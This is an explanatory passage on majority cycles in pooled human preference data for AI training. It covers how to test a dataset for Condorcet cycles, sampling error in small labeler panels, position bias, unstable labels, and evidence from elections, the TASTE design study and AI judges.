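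The size of the electorate seems to matter more than the number of options. The political elections in PrefLib, a public library of voting data, have almost as many options as the CIVS polls, but only one of the 364 lacked a Condorcet winner. The Stable Voting polls have about half as many options as the CIVS polls, yet a fifth of them lack a Condorcet winner. Subject matter could explain part of the gap between the elections and the polls, since people use the CIVS and Stable Voting websites for many questions unrelated to politics.

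The averages within CIVS also suggest that small electorates contribute to cycles. Todd and Volić report that polls with a Condorcet winner had an average of 33 ballots and 9 options. Together with the overall averages in the table, this implies that polls without one had about 10 ballots and 12 options. Andrew Myers, who runs CIVS, found in an earlier set of 10,354 polls that 17 percent of those with at least 10 votes had a cycle. The share fell to 2.1 percent for polls with at least 100 votes and 1.2 percent for those with at least 300, about the same as in Scotland.

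Ties must account for some of the missing winners, but neither Todd and Volić nor Ding and colleagues separate them from cycles. If opinion is evenly split between two options, the vote ties 25 percent of the time with ten voters and 8 percent of the time with 100. Larger polls have fewer ties as well as fewer cycles. CIVS also lets voters leave options tied or unranked, so ties can happen even with an odd number of voters. If Myers's count leaves out ties, though, cycles themselves are common in small polls.

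The way CIVS released its data may have added some ties and cycles. According to CIVS's *Conditions of data release*, the service randomly removed about 10 percent of the ballots to protect voters' privacy. In a poll of ten people, removing one ballot can turn a narrow win into a tie or create a cycle that was absent from the full set of ballots, though it can also remove a cycle. CIVS's *The Marquis de Condorcet*, a guide for the website's users, gives the share of polls with a Condorcet winner as around 99 percent. That fits Myers's figures for polls with several hundred votes but is far above the rate in the released data as a whole.

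Even these polls have a Condorcet winner more often than random rankings would. A large group that ranked ten options at random would lack one 49 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for CIVS. The Stable Voting polls are closer to chance. With five options, 21 percent of them lack a Condorcet winner when ties are counted, compared with about 25 percent for random rankings before counting ties.

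A majority cycle among nine labelers may be sampling error, because the labelers stand in for millions of users. Nine friends choosing a restaurant represent only themselves, so a cycle among them reflects what the group actually wants. Song cites simulations by Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann, who used a model fitted to real elections and surveys. Cycles appeared in 0.53 percent of simulated elections with 1,000 voters, and the rate fell toward zero as the electorate grew.

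### Ratings, missing answers and the choice of options

Most of the evidence from national elections depends on turning ratings into rankings. Barbaro and Kurella cite German data in which rankings built this way closely matched the ones respondents gave directly. But an 11-point scale hides small preferences. In the Dutch survey, 355 of the 938 respondents expressed no preference between D66 and GroenLinks, which is ten times the margin between the parties. If those people had to choose, they could easily reverse the result.

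Barbaro and Kurella tried to deal with this by adding a small random number to every rating, which breaks almost all ties. Cycles appeared about as often as before. However, random numbers split tied respondents about evenly, and real people forced to choose might lean one way. The check shows that the results can withstand random error in the ratings, but it can't reveal a cycle that depends on preferences too slight for the scale to pick up. AI preference data has the opposite problem when labelers must choose a winner, because even the slightest preference then counts as much as a strong one.

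Missing ratings can also distort how often cycles appear. Barbaro and Kurella assumed that respondents who did not rate a party liked it least. This puts little-known parties near the bottom of many people's rankings, which creates some artificial agreement and could hide cycles. When they replaced each missing rating with the party's median rating, some of the Condorcet winners changed, but cycles remained about as rare. Song instead left a respondent out of any comparison in which a score was missing. The comparisons then draw on different sets of respondents, which can create extra cycles, but Song still found very few.

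Voters never see most of the possible options, which is the hardest limitation to check. Parties choose positions and candidates to help them win, and politicians with little support often don't run. The parties that remain are few and often far apart, and voters have had years to learn where each one stands. Labelers, by contrast, usually see responses for the first time and have no agreed scale on which to place them. Another limitation is that Barbaro and Kurella compared whole parties in parliamentary elections, so their results don't show how often cycles occur among individual candidates in a district.

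## How to test a preference dataset for cycles

Elections are only indirect evidence about labelers, so a developer who wants to know whether cycles affect a preference dataset has to test the dataset itself. For each prompt, the developer finds the majority winner between each pair of responses, looks for a Condorcet winner and for cycles of three, and checks whether chance could explain the result. The counting is easy, but finding data with enough votes and ruling out errors is harder, because the majority in a small panel often differs from the majority in the wider population of labelers.

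### The votes a test needs

A test needs at least three responses to the same prompt and several labelers for every pair of those responses. It works best when the same people judge all the pairs and the dataset records who gave each answer. An odd number of labelers also helps. MultiPref has four judgments per comparison, which can split 2–2, and four labelers who are each consistent can't produce a majority cycle among three responses.

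Data with one label per pair cannot show whether a majority cycle exists. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, point out that every recorded share is either 0 or 1 in such data, and three labels can form a cycle whether they come from one labeler or several. Suppose a different member of the two-group panel judges each pair. The labels will favor A over B with probability 0.6, B over C with certainty and C over A with probability 0.4, so they form a cycle 24 percent of the time, although the panel's majorities have none. For the cyclic panel, the figure is 28.5 percent. If one consistent person judged all three pairs instead, neither panel would produce a cycle. The rate of cycles in single-label data therefore depends more on how the developer assigned pairs to labelers than on what the majority prefers.

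First choices are not enough to test for cycles either. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset collected in five countries. More than 2,500 of its sets of responses have at least ten labelers each, but each labeler picks only one favorite from a set of up to four. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) converts each four-way choice into three comparisons, in which the favorite beats each of the others. When everyone chooses from the same set, these comparisons can never form a majority cycle, because they rank the responses by how many people chose each one. In the cyclic panel, 40 labelers would choose A, 35 B and 25 C. The converted data would show A beating C by 40 to 25, although C wins by 55 to 45 when all 100 labelers compare the two.

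Most election data pose the same problem, so researchers often reconstruct the majorities with a model of voters' preferences. Regenwetter, Grofman and Marley warn in *On the model dependence of majority preference relations* (2002) that the reconstructed majorities can depend on the model.

### From votes to a list of cycles

With suitable data, the developer makes a table for each prompt, with the share of labelers who prefer the response in each row to the one in each column. This is the table for the cyclic panel:

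| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 60% | 45% |
| **B** | 40% | – | 70% |
| **C** | 55% | 30% | – |

A Condorcet winner has more than 50 percent in every cell of its row, and this table has no such row. Ma and colleagues use an equivalent table of margins. They represent each rater's preferences as a table of +1s and −1s and average the tables, so A's 60–40 win over B would become +0.2.

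The developer next checks every group of three responses for a cycle. If there are no ties, the developer can count the cyclic triples from the number of contests each response wins. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one response beats the other two. A response with *w* wins beats both others in *w*(*w* − 1)/2 triples, so adding up these numbers gives the number of triples without a cycle, and the rest are cyclic. In the cyclic panel, each response wins once, so the sum is zero and the only triple is a cycle. When some pairs tie, the developer also has to look for longer cycles.

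A useful report also gives each cycle's narrowest margin. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) does something similar with AI benchmark results, where the "voters" are measures such as accuracy and speed. It treats near-ties as abstentions and scores each cycle by the smallest gap that supports it. It finds a cycle in 51 of 57 academic subjects, but it counts a subject as cyclic if any of the 20 possible panels of three measures, chosen from six, has a cycle. A developer who searches this widely needs a baseline computed from an equally wide search.

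### The two-thirds check

Simple arithmetic limits how large the majorities in a cycle can be. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and let *p*, *q* and *r* be the shares of labelers who agree with each step. As in Condorcet's example, no consistent labeler can agree with all three steps. Therefore

*p* + *q* + *r* ≤ 2.

The smallest of three numbers cannot exceed their average, so the weakest majority in the cycle is at most two-thirds.

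Labelers who rank the responses ABC, BCA or CAB agree with two steps of the cycle, and everyone else agrees with one. The sum of the three steps' shares, minus 1, is therefore the share of labelers with one of those three rankings. In the cyclic panel the shares are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.55, and the weakest is well within the limit. They add up to 1.85, so 85 of the 100 labelers must hold one of the three rankings, which matches the panel.

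The same inequality can rule out a cycle before anyone judges the third pair. If *p* and *q* add up to 1.5 or more, *r* cannot exceed one half. In the two-group panel, 60 percent prefer A to B and everyone prefers B to C, so at most 40 percent can prefer C to A.

A sum above 2 means the votes did not come from consistent people who each judged all three pairs. Different people may have judged different pairs, or something other than response quality may have influenced the answers.

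In a panel of five, the three steps can receive at most ten votes, and a cycle needs at least nine. At least two of its three majorities must therefore be 3–2.

### How small panels create and hide cycles

A 3–2 vote is weak evidence of what a population prefers. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer A to B, and a developer asks five of them at random. The panel gets the majority wrong if three, four or all five prefer B:

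10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.317.

Nearly a third of such panels pick the wrong response. With 101 people, the error rate is about 2 percent.

Errors like these can create cycles that the population does not have. If a fifth of a population holds the ranking ABC and the rest are spread evenly over all six possible rankings, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 60 to 40. But 6.3 percent of five-person panels from this population have a cycle, almost as many as the 6.9 percent that random rankings would produce. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts of this kind would find about 63 false cycles. With panels of 101, the rate is under 2 percent.

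Sampling errors hide real cycles even more often. If a population has the same mix of rankings as the cyclic panel, only 20 percent of five-person panels show its cycle. Nearly all the others produce a consistent ranking, so the developer has no sign that it is wrong. With 101 people, about 82 percent of panels show the cycle, and most of the rest miss it because they reverse C's narrow win over A. *On the probabilities of correct or incorrect majority preference relations* argues that acting on a mistaken majority may harm society far more than cycles do. The same concern applies to preference data, because a wrong majority can distort training whether or not it is part of a cycle.

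### Baselines and resampling

Because single panels are unreliable, a developer with small panels should count cycles over many prompts and compare the total with a baseline that uses the same number of labelers, the same number of responses and the same measure of cycles. Zhu and colleagues had five designers judge all six pairs among four images for each prompt. For each criterion, such as typography or color, they counted how many of 80 prompts had at least one cycle of three images. Random rankings would be expected to produce such a cycle in 21.1 percent of prompts, so they used a binomial test to calculate the probability of getting a count at least that far from the expected one by chance.

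Random rankings would produce cycles in about 17 of 80 prompts on average. The test rejects this baseline only if nine or fewer prompts have cycles, or about 25 or more do, so it would miss a modest difference.

Rejecting random rankings also doesn't show whether the population itself has cycles, which is the developer's main question. To help answer it, the developer can build a second baseline by fitting one score to each response, simulating panels of the same size from those scores, and counting the cycles, which can only be sampling errors. If the real data have clearly more cycles, some of them are probably genuine, though lasting differences between labelers can also change the rate of false cycles.

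For a larger panel, the developer can test an individual cycle by resampling the labelers, as Barbaro and Kurella did with survey respondents. Each labeler's answers have to stay together in the new samples, because someone who prefers A to B is also more likely to prefer A to C.

In the cyclic panel, the cycle reappears in about 79 percent of new samples. Even 100 labelers are therefore too few to confidently establish a cycle whose weakest majority is 55 percent. With about 400 labelers, that share would be two standard errors above a tie.

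Resampling is of little use with five labelers because it makes every cycle look fragile, including the real ones. Even when the labelers' rankings are as cyclic as possible, with two ABC, two BCA and one CAB, the cycle reappears in only 31 percent of new samples.

### Ties, screen position and forced rankings

Larger panels reduce sampling error, but they don't correct biases in how a developer collects or combines the votes. One common source of bias is the rule for breaking ties. *Whose Gold?* compares the two experts and two crowdworkers who judged each of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs. The two experts disagreed on about half of the pairs, so the "expert majority" often depended on a tie-breaking rule. Experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 2.5 percent of pairs when a split group counted as a tie, and on 29.8 percent when the rule favored the response labeled A. Such a rule can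 create a cycle by itself if the data list three tied pairs as X–Y, Y–Z and Z–X, with the response labeled A first in each pair. Counting a tie as half a vote for each response avoids this.

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports an experiment in which labelers could answer that they had no preference, and they did so 20 percent of the time. If an interface forces a choice, labelers who are indifferent still have to vote, and their votes may depend on something as trivial as which response is on the left.

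If labelers choose the left-hand response 60 percent of the time regardless of quality, and the interface shows A left of B, B left of C and C left of A, the data will have a cycle with three 60 percent majorities. Adding labelers makes the cycle look more certain. The two-thirds check won't catch it, since the shares add up to 1.8, but it would catch a bias of 70 percent. Screen position can also hide a real cycle. In the cyclic panel, always showing A on the left would make A beat C if the placement shifted just six votes.

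Showing each pair in both orders, or in a random order for each labeler, prevents the problem. This is especially important with AI judges. *Whose Gold?* tested three language models on MultiPref, and swapping the order of the responses reversed their verdicts on 24 to 45 percent of items. For human labels that have already been collected, a rougher check is to compare how often labelers chose each position with how they rated the responses separately. Dsouza and Kovatchev's labelers chose the first response 43 percent of the time and the second 37 percent, but they also gave the first responses higher separate ratings, so the gap probably reflected quality rather than position.

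Some datasets force each person's answers into a consistent ranking. Zhu and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each designer's six choices, ranked the four images by the resulting scores, and searched those rankings for majority cycles. Consistent individual rankings can still produce majority cycles. But if a designer preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and chose the fourth image over all three or over none of them, the fit would give A, B and C equal scores. Any order among them would then come from the software rather than the designer. The raw choices, which Zhu and colleagues also released, are better for testing.

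### Pooling across prompts

When a developer compares AI models by adding up votes over many prompts, the totals can form a cycle even if labelers agree on every prompt. Suppose all labelers rank the responses of models A, B and C in the order ABC on one prompt, BCA on a second and CAB on a third. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two prompts to one. A developer training a model to answer each prompt well would have no cycle to deal with, because each prompt has a clear ranking. Pooling can also hide real cycles, as when two prompts have cycles that run in opposite directions and cancel out.

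Totals can also hide other disagreements. *Whose Gold?* examined the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which both experts agreed with each other and both crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent of these pairs, yet both groups ranked the six AI models in the same order. A stable leaderboard is therefore poor evidence that the majorities on individual prompts are reliable, and a test for cycles should examine each prompt separately before combining the counts.

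### Labels that express no stable preference

All these checks assume that labelers have preferences to record. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which treats RLHF as a problem of social science measurement, argues that many labels may not reflect genuine preferences. Survey researchers have long known that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that wording can change the answers of people who do have one.

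Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in two datasets. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a participant rated the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One participant gave a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases expressed no real preference. These cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because the researchers selected them for their inconsistency.

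The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent apart from wording. In 16.7 percent of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different words.

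They then tested whether removing inconsistent raters would change the majority's verdicts. To measure inconsistency, they sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of prompts that the same person had rated. They then repeatedly drew panels of five, either from all the raters or only from those whose ratio was below the median. A prompt counted as harmful if the majority of a panel rated it above 50. They report that excluding the less consistent raters flipped the majority's verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts.

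That figure is probably too high. According to the paper's appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3 percent) flipped when the panels came from the more consistent half of the raters, and another 11 flipped when the panels came from the less consistent half. The total is 28 prompts, or 18.7 percent, so the headline figure appears to combine the effects of two opposite filters. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, so even a random half of the raters would have flipped some verdicts.

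Another limitation is that the filter measures how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on the same theme, not whether they give the same answer twice. Some of those prompts are much more harmful than others, so someone who carefully judges the severity of each request, whatever its theme, would get a ratio near 1. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret such a ratio as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Rating every privacy question 90 and every financial question 20, on the other hand, would look highly consistent. The half that the filter classed as more consistent gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so it may partly have selected stricter raters rather than more reliable ones.

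Each flipped verdict is a single yes-or-no majority, so none of them is a cycle. But a cycle depends on three majorities, and unstable answers weaken all of them. If a fifth of the answers in the cyclic panel were coin tosses, its majorities would shrink from 60, 70 and 55 percent to 58, 66 and 54 percent. The cycle would still exist in a large population, but it would take about 620 labelers instead of 400 to put the smallest majority two standard errors above a tie. Answers that follow wording or screen position are worse than random ones, because they can push the majority in one direction.

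The format of the question also matters, because a dataset built from ratings may have different majorities from one built from direct comparisons. Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 graduate students rate responses one at a time and also compare them in pairs. The preference implied by a student's ratings matched their direct choice only 60 percent of the time, though most of the mismatches involved "no preference" in one format or the other.

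Checking whether each labeler's choices form a consistent ranking will miss most of these problems. A labeler who tosses a coin for each of the three pairs among three items still produces a consistent ranking 75 percent of the time. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) make the same point about several kinds of random choice and conclude that a low rate of individual cycles doesn't prove that people have stable preferences.

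Repeating some questions is a more direct check. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each labeler's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. For a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, they estimate that repeating 5 percent would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. The developer can then run the cycle test with and without the labelers who often contradict themselves to see whether the same cycles remain.

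## How often pooled labelers produce cycles

No one appears to have published a count of majority cycles in a large set of human preferences between chatbot responses, and the best-known datasets don't allow one. PRISM has one labeler per prompt. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have several, but those labelers see only two responses, and a cycle needs three. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also compares two responses per prompt, and it keeps only the three judgments that agreed most with one another, which removes some of the disagreement. Community Alignment comes closer, with at least ten people judging some of its sets of four responses, but it records only each person's favorite. The best direct evidence comes from a small study of AI-generated images.

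### Ten designers and 720 prompts

Zhu and colleagues built their dataset, TASTE, with two panels of five professional designers. One panel judged the images' aesthetics, and the other judged how well the images matched a written description. Each of the nine criteria had its own 80 prompts, with four images per prompt.

No designer's own choices formed a cycle, so the cycles in TASTE come from pooling designers who disagree. The table shows how many prompts had at least one majority cycle of three images. The last column gives the average agreement between two designers, measured by Kendall's τ, which is the share of image pairs they order the same way minus the share they order differently. Identical rankings score 1, and random ones average 0.

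| Panel and criterion | Prompts with a cycle (of 80) | Cycle rate | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions: typography | 5 | 6.2% | 0.22 |
| Aesthetics: typography | 6 | 7.5% | 0.12 |
| Aesthetics: visual hierarchy | 7 | 8.7% | 0.13 |
| Descriptions: color accuracy | 9 | 11.3% | 0.14 |
| Aesthetics: mood and tone | 10 | 12.5% | 0.15 |
| Aesthetics: color harmony | 11 | 13.8% | 0.10 |
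| Aesthetics: overall preference | 12 | 15.0% | 0.16 |
| Descriptions: overall preference | 12 | 15.0% | 0.16 |
| Descriptions: spatial accuracy | 12 | 15.0% | 0.18 |
| Random rankings (expected) | 17 | 21.1% | 0 |

All nine rates are below the random baseline, but only the first four differ from it significantly at the 5 percent level. After a standard correction for multiple comparisons, only the two typography results remain clearly significant. Across all the criteria, 84 of 720 prompts (11.7 percent) are cyclic, compared with about 152 expected from random rankings, so there is little doubt that the overall rate is below the baseline. The differences between criteria are no larger than chance would produce, so there is no good reason to think that opinions about spatial accuracy are more cyclic than opinions about typography.

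For comparison, Zhu and colleagues drew panels of the same shape, with five people and four items, from three older datasets:

| Dataset | What people judged | Cycle rate | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Ten kinds of sushi, ranked by about 5,000 people | 10.7% | 0.14 |
| MovieLens | The 100 most-rated films, scored from 1 to 5 | 14.6% | 0.22 |
| HPSv2 | AI-generated images for 400 prompts, ranked by ten people each | 6.0% | 0.30 |

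The HPSv2 figure covers only the four strongest image models, so obviously bad images don't explain its low cycle rate. Film viewers agree with each other more than sushi eaters do, yet they produce more cycles. This may be because many viewers give two films the same score, and any rule for ordering those films adds preferences the viewers never expressed. Film audiences may also have more distinct tastes.

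### How many of these cycles are sampling error

The majority in a panel of five often differs from the majority in the population it was drawn from, so some of TASTE's cycles must be sampling error. A simple model can roughly estimate how many. Suppose that for each prompt 39 percent of designers hold one reference ranking and the rest rank the images at random. The average agreement between two designers is then 0.39², or about 0.15, which matches TASTE. In the full population, the majority on every pair of images follows the reference ranking, so any cycle in a panel is sampling error.

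Under this model, 4.4 percent of triples still cycle in panels of five. Each prompt has four images, which form four triples, so the average is 0.175 cyclic triples per prompt. A prompt with any cycle has either one or two cyclic triples, so between 9 and 18 percent of prompts would have a cycle. TASTE's 11.7 percent is inside that range, so sampling error alone could account for every cycle that Zhu and colleagues found.

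Designers as a population could still have cycles. If one prompt in ten had a real cycle like the cyclic panel's, panels of five would reveal it only about a fifth of the time. TASTE's overall rate would then rise by one or two percentage points, which is within its margin of error.

### Why two factions never cycle

Zhu and colleagues conclude from the low rates that TASTE has no factions with incompatible tastes. They recommend one pooled model over a mixture of models because the mixture would have "no factional structure to recover". The argument fails when a population has two factions, the simplest kind of division.

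Suppose every labeler holds one of two rankings. If one group is larger, it wins every comparison on which the groups differ, so the majority ranking is that group's ranking. If the groups are the same size, every pair on which they differ is a tie, and the remaining majorities follow an order that both groups accept. Neither case produces a cycle of strict majorities. The same is true of any panel drawn from this population, so panels of five would have a cycle rate of zero.

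Average agreement and the size of the majorities, the other two statistics that Zhu and colleagues use, don't solve the problem. The average agreement between two labelers from the two-group panel is about 0.35, which is higher than the designers' agreement on any TASTE criterion. The panel would look like a population with a fairly strong shared ranking, although 40 of its 100 labelers rank the majority's favorite last.

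Suppose majorities of labelers prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. Any two of these majorities overlap, so some labelers must rank the responses ABC, some BCA and some CAB, with fewer than half of all labelers behind each ranking. Each response is therefore somebody's first choice, somebody's second and somebody's last. If all labelers agree that one of three responses is not the worst, or not the best, or not in the middle, those three cannot form a cycle.

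Real factions are less uniform than this, and two groups whose members vary can produce a cycle. Suppose 40 percent of labelers all rank the responses ABC, while the other 60 percent lean toward CBA. In the larger group, 75 percent prefer C to B, 75 percent prefer B to A, and 90 percent prefer C to A, as they would under a Luce model with weights of 9, 3 and 1. The pooled results are:

| Contest | United 40% | Divided 60% | Pooled result |
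|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 100–0 | 25–75 | 55–45 |
| B against C | 100–0 | 25–75 | 55–45 |
| C against A | 0–100 | 90–10 | 54–46 |

The united minority wins the two contests on which the larger group is divided, but loses the one on which that group is nearly unanimous. This population has two opposed factions and a real cycle, yet only 6.1 percent of five-person panels drawn from it show a cycle of either kind, compared with 6.9 percent for random rankings. A cycle rate below the random baseline therefore does not rule out factions or real cycles.

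A more direct test for factions checks whether the same labelers consistently side with one another across prompts. Zhu and colleagues measured agreement between every pair of designers and found one outlier in each panel. In the aesthetics panel, the same designer was in the most-disagreeing pair on all five criteria. The researchers treat these outliers as candidates for less weight in training or a second round of annotation. An outlier may be careless or may have a taste that is common outside the panel, and five people are too few to tell which.

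### Which disagreements could split labelers three ways

Disagreement itself is common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that labelers chose different winners on 39 percent of response pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. They read samples of these disagreements by hand and sorted the causes into ten categories, with some pairs fitting more than one. The table shows seven of the categories.

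| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects personal taste rather than labelers' mistakes. The hand-coding only partly supports this, because a plausible reason to disagree about a pair isn't necessarily a particular labeler's reason. Some disagreement may also arise because individual labelers are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who saw the same pair again after three days chose the same side 68 percent of the time. Two different TASTE designers agreed on about 58 percent of pairs. The tasks differ too much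 for a close comparison, but much of the disagreement between two people could come from choices that neither would reliably repeat.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) classifies sources of annotator disagreement and separates systematic from random variation. This distinction matters for cycles because random errors can produce false cycles in a small panel but average out in a large one. Only systematic differences between labelers can sustain a cycle in a large population, and most of the causes in the table would not do so on their own.

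Length is the most common cause of disagreement, and it orders responses from short to long. Labelers who prefer either extreme will usually rank a medium answer second. If nobody ranks the medium answer last, there can be no cycle. Technical complexity works in much the same way. When labelers disagree about whether an AI should refuse a request, the responses also fall roughly in order, from full help through partial help to refusal. Labelers on both sides may rank partial help last, but if everyone does, a cycle is still impossible.

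A prompt with three plausible readings is a better candidate for a cycle, because three groups of labelers may each prefer a different response. A cycle then depends on their second choices. If the groups agree on which responses are better written and choose second place on that basis, the majority will have a consistent order. A cycle requires the second choices to rotate too, as in the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB.

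Labelers who weigh several qualities differently are probably the likeliest source. Suppose three responses rank as follows on three qualities:

| Quality | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | A | B | C |
| Readability | B | C | A |
| Tone | C | A | B |

If a third of labelers care mainly about each quality, the pool has Condorcet's cycle. But the responses' strengths have to rotate in just this way, and the groups have to be similar in size. The cycle disappears if readable responses also tend to have the best tone, or if one response is weak on everything. Zhu and colleagues believe that a few objective cues, such as whether bodies look anatomically plausible, mostly determine which photo-style images people prefer. That would fit the low cycle rate in the HPSv2 data.

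TASTE allows a weak test of this idea because it includes both overall judgments, which combine several qualities, and judgments on narrower criteria. Cycles appeared in 15.0 percent of the 160 prompts judged on overall preference and 10.7 percent of the 560 judged on narrower criteria. The difference is in the expected direction, but it could easily be due to chance.

### Cycles among metrics, AI judges and one model's answers

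Much higher cycle rates appear elsewhere in AI research, usually because the "voters" are not people. In *Beyond Arrow*, they are metrics for comparing language models. The 51 of 57 academic subjects with a cycle come from HELM, a benchmark that tests 23 models on accuracy, speed and other measures. In formal logic, for example, three models finished in these orders:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
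|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Response time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Output length (shorter is better) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

This is the same pattern as Condorcet's example. Metrics are much more likely than people to produce it, because more accurate models are often slower and each metric measures only one quality. A person who values accuracy still cares somewhat about a long wait. The search also covered many combinations, since 23 models form 1,771 triples for each set of three metrics.

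Other studies count cycles in the choices of a single AI judge. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models, both now superseded, compare answers from three AI systems to the same instruction. The stronger judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was inconsistent on 4.0 percent of instructions when one system was clearly best and another clearly worst, and on 8.5 percent when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21 to 23 percent regardless of the gaps in quality. Tossing a coin for each pair would give 25 percent, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely distinguishing the answers. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 AI systems when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions.

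*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 67.96 percent for another judge, Qwen2.5-Max, but uses a different measure, the share of responses that belong to any cyclic group. In such a group, a chain of wins and ties leads from each response to every other. One reversed comparison can put every response in a cyclic group. If a judge ranks 14 responses in perfect order, except that the last beats the first, the rate is 100 percent, even though only 12 of the 364 triples (3.3 percent) cycle. *Taming the Judge* (2025) treats cycles in AI feedback mainly as measurement error and removes them before training. That makes sense for an inconsistent judge, but doing the same to human votes would overrule a real majority.

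A single language model can also behave like a divided population. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested seven models on 50 items in each of four tasks, repeating every comparison with different wordings and in both orders. Two tasks were subjective, asking which joke was funnier or whom a runaway car should hit. The other two had right answers; one, for example, asked which of two cities has more people. In nearly every case, the choices were too irregular to come from one ranking with random noise.

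However, the test looks for violations of *strong stochastic transitivity*, not for majority cycles. Under this rule, if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C by at least the larger of the two margins. The two-group panel breaks the rule because A beats B and all labelers prefer B to C, but only 60 percent prefer A to C. The violation shows that the panel is divided, though its majority preferences still form a consistent ranking.

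The study's opening illustration has the same problem. It combines two modes of preference, ABC and BCA, the same rankings as in the two-group panel, and shows a cycle. A cycle can appear if each comparison is a single draw from one mode or the other, but it would vanish with enough repetitions, even if the model's choices within each mode were noisy. For A to beat B overall, the first mode's preference for A over B must outweigh the second mode's preference for B over A. The first mode prefers A to C even more strongly than A to B, and the second prefers C to A less strongly than B to A, so A must also beat C.

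The same study estimated that human answers to the car dilemmas, from the Moral Machine experiment, came from the equivalent of 2.6 equally common rankings, each with some noise. Having more than two rankings makes a three-way split possible but doesn't show that one exists. Extra rankings also don't always represent different values, since accounting for one model's answers about city populations took the equivalent of nearly five.

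### What carries over from elections

Elections and large polls rarely produce cycles, partly because of conditions that labeling lacks. Thousands of people vote in an election, but only a handful judge a typical chatbot response, so false cycles from small samples will be much more common in preference data. A familiar left-right spectrum also helps prevent cycles among voters, and chatbot responses have no such spectrum.

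Clear differences in quality probably protect against cycles, as differences in popularity do among politicians. When the differences in quality are large, almost everyone's ranking reflects them, so the rankings are unlikely to split in the rotating pattern that creates a cycle.

Many responses, however, are nearly identical. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who collected Community Alignment, compared 21 language models with the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries. They found that the models' English answers strongly favored secular values and self-expression. In 60 to 80 percent of cases, none of four sampled responses leaned toward tradition, or toward physical and economic security. Labelers who would disagree about religion or tradition then have no chance to do so, which hides factions and any cycles among them. The remaining contests are close, and small panels will decide them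 almost at random. A cycle among near-identical responses also matters less, because a developer loses little by picking any of them.

More varied responses would reveal more of the disagreement. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked one model to write four responses representing diverse values, the share of sets that included a traditional response rose from 15 to 60 percent. Cycles might also become more common, but only if people's values divide in a way that produces them.

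One survey of people in five countries suggests that pooled labelers often don't produce cycles. When people chose among responses written to represent different values, their average positions formed a single hump near the middle in every country, with many people on each side. Opinion that is symmetric around a center produces no cycles, even when it has several dimensions. However, averaging over many prompts could hide sharper divisions on individual prompts.

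### An estimate for small panels and large populations

The ranges below are judgments based on this evidence, not measurements. They apply when the same people compare all the responses, no pairs tie, and the responses are ordinary model outputs rather than examples chosen to divide people.

| Situation | Any cycle | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Five labelers, three responses | 2–5% | 2–5% |
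| Five labelers, four responses | 6–15% | 4–10% |
| Large population, three responses | 0.1–3% | 0.1–3% |
| Large population, four responses | 0.3–9% | 0.2–6% |

The range for five labelers and four responses comes from TASTE and its reference datasets. The table's estimate of how often such a panel has no Condorcet winner assumes that about two-thirds of panels with a cycle lack one, as with random rankings. For TASTE as a whole, this implies that about 8 percent of prompts have no Condorcet winner. The range for three responses comes from the same data, because each set of four responses contains four sets of three. If the responses are nearly identical, cycle rates could reach those for random rankings, which are 6.9 percent for three responses and 21.1 percent for four. If different people judge each pair, the cycle rate for three responses could be as high as 25 percent.

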